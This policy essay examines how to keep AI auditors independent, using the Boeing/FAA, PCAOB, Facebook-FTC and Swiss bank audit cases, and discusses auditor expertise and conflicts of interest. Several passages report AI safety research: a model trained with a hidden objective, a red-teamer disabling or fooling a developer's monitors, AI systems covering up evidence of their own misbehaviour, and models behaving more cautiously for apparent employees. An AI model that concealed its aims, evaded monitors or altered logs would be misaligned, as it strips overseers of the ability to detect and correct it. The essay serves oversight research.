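An authority could plant a fault and check whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Researchers at Anthropic ran a related experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), training a model to pursue a concealed aim and asking four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one limited to using the model as a customer would. The experiment tested skill and access more than honesty, because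 the teams knew there was something to find and no client wanted them to miss it. A fair test of honesty would have to take place during a real audit, without the auditor or the developer's negotiators knowing about the fault.

The small number of AI developers is a further obstacle. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were working, and the researchers had over 13,000 readings to analyse. Short and colleagues used nearly 17,000 audits to detect a difference of 0.6 violations. If five or six AI developers each had two audits a year, an authority might be unable to distinguish an 8 percent tendency to leniency from ordinary variation even after a decade. Random assignment would also be less random with only three or four qualified evaluators, some of whom would have conflicts of interest with the developer being audited.

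It also matters whether the developer gives up paying the auditor or choosing it. METR and Transluce already decline payment from the companies they are embedded in, which removes the kind of influence that the factory study mostly measured, but they still need those companies to invite them. The Korean studies come closest to isolating the effect of taking away a company's choice of auditor, but their findings conflict.

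## Does answering to a regulator reduce the pressure when the company still pays?

In most proposals for AI audits, the developer still pays the auditor, and a duty to a regulator is supposed to offset the influence of the fee. Evidence from Gujarat gives some reason to doubt that this works. Ordinary auditors there reported to the pollution board and still invented readings, though the board hardly ever checked their work.

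Regulators have relied on aircraft engineers at Boeing, auditors of American listed companies, privacy assessors at Facebook and audit firms at Swiss banks, all paid by the companies they check while performing a public duty. None of these cases isolates the effect of the reporting line, because other things changed at the same time or the regulator never tried an alternative.

### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

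The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, and it has never had enough engineers to check every part. For more than fifty years it has let private engineers, many of them employees of the manufacturer, make some of the certification findings on its behalf. Under the older system, the FAA appointed each engineer, who dealt regularly with a particular FAA official, even when a manufacturer such as Boeing paid the engineer's salary.

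In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which delegates the work to a company instead of to individuals. Boeing received its authorization in 2009 and began to appoint and manage the engineers itself, eventually about 1,500 of them. Its managers and advisers now stood between these engineers and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer. Boeing still paid the engineers, and they still had to represent the FAA's interests, but the company now chose them and largely controlled what reached the regulator.

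*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of the results. The staff wrote it after two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had between 42 and 45 employees, about two dozen of them engineers, and each engineer had more than 60 Boeing representatives to oversee. The FAA also delegated more certification tasks to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before the aircraft was certified.

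That same month Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the more than 520 people who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure, and four in five of those had experienced it more than once. Respondents attributed the pressure to heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about being both a representative of the FAA and a Boeing expert. The survey also found that 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting pressure. When Congress questioned Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, he instead emphasized that 97 percent understood the process for reporting it. That is compatible with the 29 percent finding, since people can understand the process and still be afraid to use it.

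The survey cannot show that the 2009 change caused the pressure, because there is no comparable survey of engineers under the old system. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that FAA appointees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed. That is one person's recollection, but it fits how the appointments worked. An international team of aviation regulators also found signs of undue pressure, and Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about it, in June 2019 and March 2020.

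The most serious failures involved information that never left the company. The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. When it activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew this but did not tell the FAA. In 2016 another representative asked what would happen if the software activated repeatedly. Boeing made small adjustments and decided that no requirement had been violated, and the question did not reach the FAA.

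According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, no rule specifically required the representatives to pass on such concerns. They had to tell the FAA whether the design complied with its regulations, and a design could comply and still produce a worrying test result. Pressure may have discouraged them from volunteering more, but the rules allowed them to stay silent. Illinois's AI auditors will likewise have no duty to tell the state about a dangerous result.

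### What the 2020 reform changed

Congress tightened the system in December 2020. Since January 2022, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code has required FAA approval for each new representative at an aircraft manufacturer. The agency must decide within 30 days and may not hand the decision back to the company. It can withdraw an approval at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate, and no court can review the withdrawal. Previously, removing an FAA representative was difficult, and one case took over three years.

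The law also made it illegal for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large aircraft to interfere with a representative's work, with a civil penalty for the supervisor personally. FindLaw's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* defines interference to include threats, harassment and other "blatant or egregious" behaviour meant to influence the representative, as well as other duties that conflict with the work for the FAA. Including conflicting duties is useful because nobody has to prove a manager's intentions. But a representative who experiences interference must report it to a company office, which investigates and passes reports to the FAA.

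In 2023 and early 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reviewed Boeing, holding more than 250 interviews and reading over 4,000 pages of company documents. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, concluded that Boeing's restructuring of its ODA unit had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still influence a representative's salary and place in the order of layoffs.

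Representatives told the panel that managers had treated them differently and sometimes reassigned them, according to CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024). ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that some had not received an expected raise after bringing up a safety concern. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation. An individual case would be hard to settle, since a manager can nearly always give another reason for a disappointing raise.

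The reform therefore seems to have reduced the pressure and pushed some of it into less visible forms. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for aviation, agreed that retaliation had become harder but said interference was still occurring (Senator Cantwell's office, 2024). In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. Nobody has published a repeat of the 2016 survey with the same questions, which would be the simplest way to measure the change.

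An outside AI auditor would be better protected than these engineers in one respect, because a developer can only stop being a client, while Boeing controls a representative's whole career. This advantage is smaller for an auditor with only two or three possible clients.

### Inspecting the auditors of listed companies

American financial auditing offers better evidence, because researchers can compare auditors who face a public inspector with others who don't. Until 2002 the accounting profession largely regulated itself through peer review, in which firms examined each other. That year a new law gave the job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies still hired and paid their auditors, but the law moved those decisions from managers to a committee of independent directors.

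The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms, and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It gets its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects for funding.

Inspectors pick some of a firm's recent audits, mainly those where mistakes seem likely, then read the working papers and question the people who did the work. They don't normally repeat the audit. A serious deficiency means the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence, whether or not the accounts were wrong. Inspectors found at least one serious deficiency in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46 percent in 2023. These figures overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors mainly pick risky ones.

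The published part of an inspection report doesn't name the clients. Criticisms of the firm's general quality controls also stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Lennox and Pittman found in 2010 that the reports had little effect on which auditors companies chose, whereas the older peer reviews had influenced that choice. Inspections therefore work mainly because firms fear the board, and much less because they fear embarrassment in the market.

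In a 2016 paper, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, with those in countries that did not, which then included China. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. Their clients' profits also depended less on unusual estimates by managers. Both groups were paid by their clients, so the comparison comes close to testing whether oversight can offset the pressure from that payment. But countries that refuse foreign inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits.

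DeFond and Lennox (2017) instead followed the same audit firms over several years and looked at what each did after inspectors criticised its audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Firms that received more criticism later issued more negative opinions. Some of the additional negative opinions were for clients whose accounts did contain errors, so the auditors had become better at identifying real problems, not just more cautious. Fees also rose, probably because the firms did more work.

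Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used the staggered start of inspections to compare companies before and after their auditors came under the new regime. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to profit announcements afterwards, apparently because investors considered the figures more reliable.

Some of the improvement came from auditors leaving the market. In an earlier paper, DeFond and Lennox counted more than 600 small auditors that stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 law. These auditors had done worse work than those that stayed, and their former clients became more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor. Auditors who left the AI market would be harder to replace, because it has only a handful of qualified evaluators.

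These studies agree fairly well on the direction of the effect but provide less evidence of its size. They measure warnings, estimates and share prices, which can't be converted into a number of faults that auditors would otherwise have hidden. In terms of the incentive condition, an inspector raises the chance that somebody discovers a softened report, but the auditor still loses the client's future business if it delivers bad news.

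The pressure also led one firm to cheat on the inspections themselves. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had a poor inspection record and hired people from the PCAOB. Between 2015 and 2017 it obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and its staff improved the files for those audits. The firm evidently feared the inspectors, but for a time it found this easier than doing better audits. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams.

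### The board's position in 2026

The PCAOB is itself exposed to political pressure, because the SEC appoints its five members and can replace them. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, after a change of president, and the next chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision because its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman of the board, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members. The board began the year with a budget of about $362 million, roughly 9 percent less than in 2025.

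Supporters of abolishing the board argued that the SEC could do the same work without a separate organisation and its high salaries. They may be right about cost, but inspections deter an auditor only if it expects them to continue, and audit firms now have reason to wonder how strict the board will be in a few years.

### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would be a non-profit so that it could pay more than the government does. It would set minimum standards for auditors, check whether they meet them, publish analysis of the market, and grant or withdraw accreditation. For serious violations, it could fine an auditor or refer the case for enforcement.

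They suggest that the overseer could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This back-check would be more demanding than the PCAOB's usual review of audit files. For the chatbot's biological safety case, a second team that ran its own tests might discover that the first had asked the wrong questions, even if the files showed that the first team had documented its tests properly.

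The overseer could examine every audit because there are so few AI developers. The PCAOB has to sample, which is why KPMG could benefit from knowing which audits would be inspected. But the overseer would struggle to keep developers anonymous, as the PCAOB does with audit clients, because readers could easily guess which of five or six developers an inspection report described. It would have to publish less or accept that its criticism of an auditor also reveals something about a developer.

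Brundage and colleagues anticipate some of the political difficulty and want the overseer to have several sources of money, many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and standards that more than one country endorses. Several governments could each have the power to appoint and remove some board members, so no single government could replace the whole board the way the SEC can. This arrangement could also produce deadlock, particularly if the governments disagreed about whether a leading developer deserved protection.

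They also acknowledge that an overseer requires legislation, which takes time. Until then, they would have AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent reviews of auditors' work. These reviews could test whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Some of the funding would come from the companies under audit, so the reviewers would also need protection from those companies.

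### Facebook's privacy assessor

In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for twenty years. Facebook chose and paid the accounting firm PwC, and an FTC official had to approve the choice.

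PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The data came from as many as 87 million people. The FTC already had PwC's report on file when the story became a scandal in March 2018.

No one has shown that Facebook pressed PwC to overlook anything, and under the terms of the work it had little need to. Facebook described its own controls, and PwC tested whether they operated as described. The 2012 order did not stop an assessor from relying heavily on what managers asserted. PwC could reach a favourable conclusion in good faith without asking whether the controls were the right ones, and so could a compliance reviewer of an AI developer.

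The FTC changed these terms in a new settlement in 2019, when Facebook also agreed to pay a penalty of $5 billion.

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Facebook, with the FTC's approval | Facebook, with the FTC's approval |
| Removal | No special protection for the assessor | The FTC can remove the assessor; Facebook needs the agreement of a committee of independent directors |
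| Evidence | The assessor may rely on managers' assertions | The assessor must gather facts, sample and test, and may not rely primarily on managers' assertions |
| Honesty towards the assessor | No separate rule | Facebook may not misrepresent facts to the assessor |
| Reporting | First assessment goes to the FTC, later ones when it asks | The FTC receives the assessments; the assessor also reports to the directors' committee every quarter |

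In May 2023 the FTC announced that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme serious enough to put the public at risk. It used this finding to propose stricter terms, including a ban on profiting from minors' data. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected the proposal as a political stunt. Whether or not the proposal was justified, the assessor had reported serious problems even though the company was paying for the assessment.

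Under both orders, Facebook paid the assessor and the FTC had a say in who did the work. The orders differed most in what the assessor had to examine and how secure its position was. This suggests that the duty to gather evidence may matter as much as who receives the report, although the comparison involves only one company. Any new assessor would also have expected much closer scrutiny after Cambridge Analytica.

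### Audit firms in Swiss banks

Switzerland has relied on this arrangement longer and more heavily than most countries. Its financial regulator, FINMA, has a fairly small staff and uses private audit firms to check whether banks obey supervisory law. The bank chooses and pays the firm, but FINMA sets requirements for what the firm examines, and the firm sends its report to both FINMA and the bank's directors. If the firm finds a serious breach, it must tell FINMA immediately. If the breach is less serious, the firm gives the bank a deadline to fix it and tells FINMA if the bank misses the deadline.

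FINMA can also require a bank to change its audit firm in justified cases, and a separate public authority licenses and inspects audit firms. Swiss law therefore contains many of the mechanisms needed for AI auditors to answer to a regulator.

The International Monetary Fund nevertheless criticised the arrangement in its 2014 and 2019 reviews of Swiss supervision. It saw a conflict of interest in letting banks appoint and pay the firms that inspected them for the state, and advised that FINMA should make the appointments, though the bank could still bear the cost. FINMA could already appoint a specialist itself at the bank's expense, but it used this power for particular problems. In 2019 it reduced routine audits, especially of smaller and safer institutions, and told the audit firms to concentrate on the main risks. This lowered the banks' costs, but the banks still hired their own auditors.

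In March 2023 Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, lost the confidence of its depositors after years of scandals and losses, and the government arranged its sale to UBS. The failure revived the proposal that FINMA, the financial regulator, should appoint banks' audit firms itself. The Swiss government took up the idea in its April 2024 report on bank stability. Its wider package of reforms would take effect in 2028 at the earliest.

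The case against the auditors is weaker than the timing suggests. FINMA later disclosed that its own staff carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and identified 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risks. FINMA therefore knew about many serious problems at the bank. It also repeatedly opened enforcement proceedings, but it had no power to impose fines and could not make the managers change quickly enough.

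The audit firms may still have been biased. Five days before the sale, Credit Suisse published PwC's opinion that the bank's controls over financial reporting had not been effective at the end of 2022. The bank admitted that they had not been effective at the end of 2021 either, although PwC had approved them that year. PwC may have missed the weakness because the weakness was hard to see, or because PwC had interpreted doubtful evidence in its client's favour. The public evidence doesn't show which. Bank secrecy also prevents researchers from seeing most of the reports to FINMA, so hardly anyone outside FINMA could have noticed if the fee had led auditors to soften them.

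### What if the regulator ignores the report?

A reporting line does little good if the official at the end of it fails to act, as happened repeatedly at the FAA. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor on a rudder cable problem on the 737 MAX and on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that FAA test pilots knew Boeing had redesigned MCAS in 2016 but didn't tell the FAA officials deciding what pilots should learn about it. An FAA employee complained anonymously in a 2020 survey that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want."

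The FTC had an early warning about Facebook too. In its first assessment, in 2013, PwC reported seeing only limited evidence that Facebook checked how some phone makers used the data it shared with them, but still reached a favourable overall conclusion. The FTC blacked out the finding when it released the report, so the public learned of it only in 2018, from a letter Facebook wrote to a senator. The agency had about 40 people working on privacy for the whole country and may not have had time to pursue the finding.

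A regulator that ignores a finding still leaves evidence of what it knew. Congress could reconstruct much of what the FAA had known about the 737 MAX because the agency had to hand over its files. If an AI auditor reports only to the developer, the developer may later be the only one able to show that it received a warning. The prospect of an inquiry gives officials some reason to act, but a weak one if the harm is unlikely to occur before they change jobs.

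Legislators could strengthen that reason by requiring the regulator to answer each serious finding in writing by a deadline and to send a copy to an inspector general or a legislative committee. An official who decided that no action was necessary would have to sign the decision. The regulator also needs the power to act, as the Swiss case and the British review of Royal Bank of Scotland show. If it could not stop a release, its written answer would mostly serve as a record for later review.

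Auditors may also fail to use a reporting line to the regulator. A 1995 American law requires a financial auditor who discovers a serious illegal act to tell the company's directors, and to make sure the SEC hears about it if they do nothing. Congress's auditors counted only 29 such reports between 1996 and May 2003, a period that included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Some auditors had missed the frauds, and others could avoid a report if the directors took some remedial action. The duty also applies only after the auditor decides that an act is serious and illegal, which gives an auditor who would rather not report plenty of room to decide that it isn't.

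### Would staff tell the auditor less?

Employees may also be less open with an auditor who reports to the state. If METR's team at Anthropic had to pass serious findings to a government, an engineer there might consult a lawyer before mentioning a failed test, and managers might tell staff not to put their doubts in writing.

Aviation has faced this problem. In the mid-1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots and air traffic controllers to report their mistakes, but they distrusted it because it could take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA has received the reports instead. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the reports, and the FAA generally waives its penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. The system has collected more than a million reports. Many of the people who filed them would probably have kept quiet if they could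 have reported only to the regulator.

According to ArcaMax, the Boeing panel also found that the FAA had asked some of the company's representatives to report on matters outside their delegated functions. If colleagues suspect that an engineer in this role may pass anything they say to the government, they will tell the engineer less, including about matters within those functions.

In an invented example, a developer has ten serious faults. An auditor who answers only to the developer learns of eight because staff talk openly, but reports just 60 percent of them plainly, or 4.8 on average. An auditor with a duty to the regulator learns of only six but reports 90 percent of them plainly, or 5.4, slightly more than the first auditor. If staff became so guarded that the second auditor learned of only five, it would report 4.5, fewer than the first. Nobody has measured these proportions for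 an AI developer.

How much information an auditor loses when employees become more careful depends partly on how the auditor gathers evidence. An auditor who can search training records, run tests and read internal messages relies less on what employees volunteer. Boeing's representatives already knew about the ten-second simulator result, so a duty to report it would have helped even if their colleagues had then become more careful. An outsider who doesn't know where to look may learn of a problem only through a casual remark.

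A law could limit the loss by requiring the auditor to report the fault but not the person who mentioned it. For example, an auditor that confirmed an engineer's tip from the logs could send the regulator only the logs. In a team of four, though, managers might still guess who had talked, so the engineer would also need protection from dismissal. The auditor would still have to name an engineer who had switched off the monitor to hide a result, because the regulator would need to know who did it.

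## What does independence cost in expertise?

Strict rules against ties to frontier AI developers make auditors more independent but leave fewer people who can do the work. An auditor can use an engineer's remark about a failed test, for example, only if they understand why the test mattered. Many people with that understanding gained it at a frontier AI developer, and some still have shares, friends or job prospects there.

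### A small pool

METR had 20 employees in 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* and a METR job advertisement from about that time, *Head of People*. By November 2026 it listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. With 25 technical people, it could put a team of six, like the one at Anthropic, inside each of four developers, leaving one person for all other work.

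Some of METR's funding figures are pledges and others are money received, so they are easy to misread. In October 2024, a group of donors called the Audacious Project raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million. The tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and spent $8.2 million. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. That is more than eight times what METR spent in 2024, although donors may pay it over several years.

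Money therefore no longer seems to be METR's main constraint. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, citing an interview with Business Insider, reports that METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the donations. A few months earlier, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described strong interest from candidates. Both can be true if many people apply but few are good enough.

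Auditors need a wide range of skills as well as enough people. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Six people can't cover training, biology, computer security and everything else a developer does. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that METR's team at Anthropic would spend most of its time just keeping up with the company's documents.

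### Pay and shares

The most METR paid any employee in 2024 was $243,560, though a few others earned slightly more in total because related organisations also paid them. METR's *Careers* now advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but METR is a non-profit and has no shares to offer. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic commonly advertised base salaries of $300,000 or more for research engineers, plus shares, which for early employees can be worth far more than the salary.

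Universities are further behind on pay. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) puts the median pay of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics between $80,000 and $124,000. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

Hashim's newsletter suggests that access may tempt experts even more than money, since those who want to see the most advanced models have to join the companies that build them. One of its examples is Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. Five months earlier, he had co-written *Frontier AI Auditing* with Brundage and others. The move was not improper, but an audit profession will grow slowly if developers keep hiring the people who know most about auditing.

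Nobody knows how many qualified people hold shares in developers, because former employees of a private company don't generally have to disclose their holdings.

### What each conflict rule would exclude

A ban on auditors holding equity in the developer would mainly exclude former employees. Barnes, who spent three years at OpenAI before founding METR, wrote in an online comment that she had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before, to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. But former employees of a private developer can usually sell only when the company arranges or permits a sale, so a strict ban could let the developer influence when they become eligible to audit it.

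The ban would also have to cover shares in rival developers, since an auditor who owned part of OpenAI could profit from a harsh report on Anthropic. It would need an exception for diversified funds, because almost anyone with a pension invested in American shares owns a little of Google's parent company and Meta.

A cooling-off period excludes the people with the most recent knowledge of a developer from auditing it. METR announced in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that it had hired Tom Cunningham, a senior economist who had most recently been a data scientist at OpenAI. A 12-month rule like the one in California's AB 1405 would have kept him off audits of his old area of responsibility at OpenAI for up to a year, but he could have audited Anthropic immediately. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, which could also deter recruits who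 hope to join a developer later.

A ban on paid advice would affect METR and Apollo Research very differently. Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. If a regulator counted paid evaluations as advice, Apollo could not audit its own clients.

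METR would satisfy a ban on payment because it accepts no money from AI companies. But it does advise them. In 2025 it recommended changes to OpenAI's safety experiments on the gpt-oss models, and many developers have adopted safety policies that build on an approach METR prototyped. An auditor can become as attached to advice it gave for free as to advice it sold. AB 1405's ban on auditing one's own work addresses this problem more directly than a ban on payment.

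The number of people who remain depends heavily on whether the rules cover ties to every developer or only to the one under audit. In an invented example, 50 people outside the developers can judge a safety case:

- 20 of them hold shares in a developer.
- 10 left a developer within the past year, and 8 of these also hold shares.
- 15 gave a developer paid advice within the past year, and 7 of these also hold shares or left recently.

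Suppose that each tie involves only one of five developers and that the ties divide equally among them.

| Which ties disqualify an auditor | People left |
|---|---|
| Shares, recent employment or paid advice at any developer | 20 |
| Shares in any developer; recent employment or paid advice only at the developer under audit | 28 on average |
| Shares, recent employment or paid advice only at the developer under audit | At least 41 |

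The middle rule excludes people who could profit from a rival's misfortune but keeps more of the pool than the strictest one. In reality, the ties probably cluster at OpenAI and Anthropic, so audits of those two would lose more people than the average audit. A rule can also leave plenty of people but nobody with a particular skill. If only three of the 50 know how to test a model for concealed aims, and all three recently left the same developer, nobody eligible could do that part of its audit.

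### Friends and former colleagues

No rule can remove all the ties between evaluators and developers. Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams before he launched AVERI, an auditing institute, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Barnes disclosed in her comment that she had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left OpenAI, but said that, based on more recent legal advice, she thought it was probably unenforceable. In May 2024 OpenAI said it was releasing most former employees from such agreements.

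Having worked at a developer can also bias an evaluator against it. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. A developer could cite that history to question a bad report from METR, just as a sceptic could cite her former shares to question a good one.

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies. It does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from the evaluation of that developer. These policies address financial conflicts better than personal ties. Embedded evaluators may grow as friendly with a company's staff as resident inspectors do. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo told Krywko that such friendships would make the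 company harder to criticise.

### Able but uninformed

An independent expert may lack information rather than skill. METR specialises in measuring what AI agents can do, but according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its researchers had not expected Anthropic's progress to accelerate as much as they found in their November 2026 report. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. With inside access, METR found a doubling, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

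The unreleased models made it hard to argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. Anyone who looked only at public models could still argue this. thezvi says he had already expected the result without any access. But an auditor needs evidence that others can assess, which a good guess from outside doesn't provide.

METR's three-week placement at Anthropic in early 2026 also produced findings that an equally skilled researcher without inside access could not have made. A METR researcher played a misbehaving AI model and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors. The researcher also found that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had covered the notes and brainstorming behind it. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI.

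Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need people who can explain what matters, so an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none.

Inside access can also distort the evidence. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason at greater length and more critically, when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator who tests a model only from an employee's account might see safer behavior than the public does. This is another reason to repeat tests from an ordinary customer account.

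### Borrowed computers and borrowed models

Evaluators need a lot of computing power, and much of it comes from the companies they evaluate. METR uses "significant free tokens", meaning that developers let it run their models without charge. OpenAI is supplying Apollo with tools and computing power for its tests, according to thezvi. This support is not cash, but an evaluator that lost it would have to find the money elsewhere or run fewer tests. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* adds that researchers with no relationship to a developer often cannot get full access to its models and training data.

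Donors could pay for the computing instead. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for the research group's compute budget. That would cover the credits for one and a half investigations like the one into the Hugging Face attack. Donors can afford a few such investigations a year, but regular audits of several developers would need larger, steadier funding.

A financially independent auditor would still have to choose an AI model to help it read the evidence. The developer's model may be unreliable, as in the Hugging Face investigation, but using a rival's model on the rival's servers would send the developer's secrets to a competitor. The auditor could keep those secrets safe by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, but such models are usually less capable.

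A human can check some of the AI's work by sampling it. Suppose a model reads 10,000 transcripts from a training run and marks them all harmless. If the auditor reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds none harmful, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the transcripts are harmful. That still allows for almost 100 harmful transcripts, and in a safety case about sabotage a single one could matter. Sampling is therefore better at catching a model that makes frequent mistakes than one that hides a few rare events.

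The developer's internal tools create a similar problem. An embedded evaluator sees what the company's logging system has recorded, and METR warned in October that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. METR wants developers to protect these tools as strictly as other security-critical systems. An auditor could compare the logs with records that the models cannot alter, but only if the developer keeps them.

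Security is one good reason for evaluators to work on the developer's equipment. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but a small non-profit will find it hard to guard an unreleased model as well as a large company can. Working on a laptop that Anthropic controls leaves it with less to guard.

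### Can public bodies hire the talent?

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they do not want to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. The UK AI Security Institute's record suggests that a government can hire capable people if it pays enough. Britain gave the taskforce that became the institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and the institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, at OpenAI.

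In 2025 the institute advertised most technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a civil service salary and a technical allowance. The top of that range, about $190,000, was less than METR's highest salary in 2024 and far less than a developer would pay a senior researcher.

The staff have done work that developers found useful. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The institute also wrote Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR's evaluation platform, Hawk, uses Inspect, so in this case a private evaluator depends on software written by a public one. In April 2026 the institute published an evaluation of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

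The institute has also criticised its own field. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which its researchers found that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. An auditor of a safety case has to recognise such faults. They also mean that some of the expertise developers and evaluators are competing for is less reliable than it looks. José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI evaluation, told Transformer that the field was "in disarray".

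Keeping the staff may be harder than hiring them. According to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026), Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse left the institute after a year as a communications officer so that she could speak freely. Her case shows one drawback of government work, but a single departure from the communications team is not evidence of how many engineers leave. Developers can offer engineers several times the pay, so government employers have to make up the difference in other ways.

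Other public bodies are in a weaker position. In May 2026, Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* reported that it was unclear whether the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had enough funding. In September, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed the centre's $10 million, which is far less than METR's new commitments.

The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that the Commission has hired METR and other outside specialists to help its regulators spot signs that AI models are evading human oversight. Hiring them suggests that the office lacked some specialised knowledge, although well-staffed regulators hire consultants too.

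California's Government Operations Agency probably has the most to learn. It mainly oversees the state's purchasing, personnel and information technology, but it now has to decide, with help from its working groups, who is competent to assess the risks of frontier AI.

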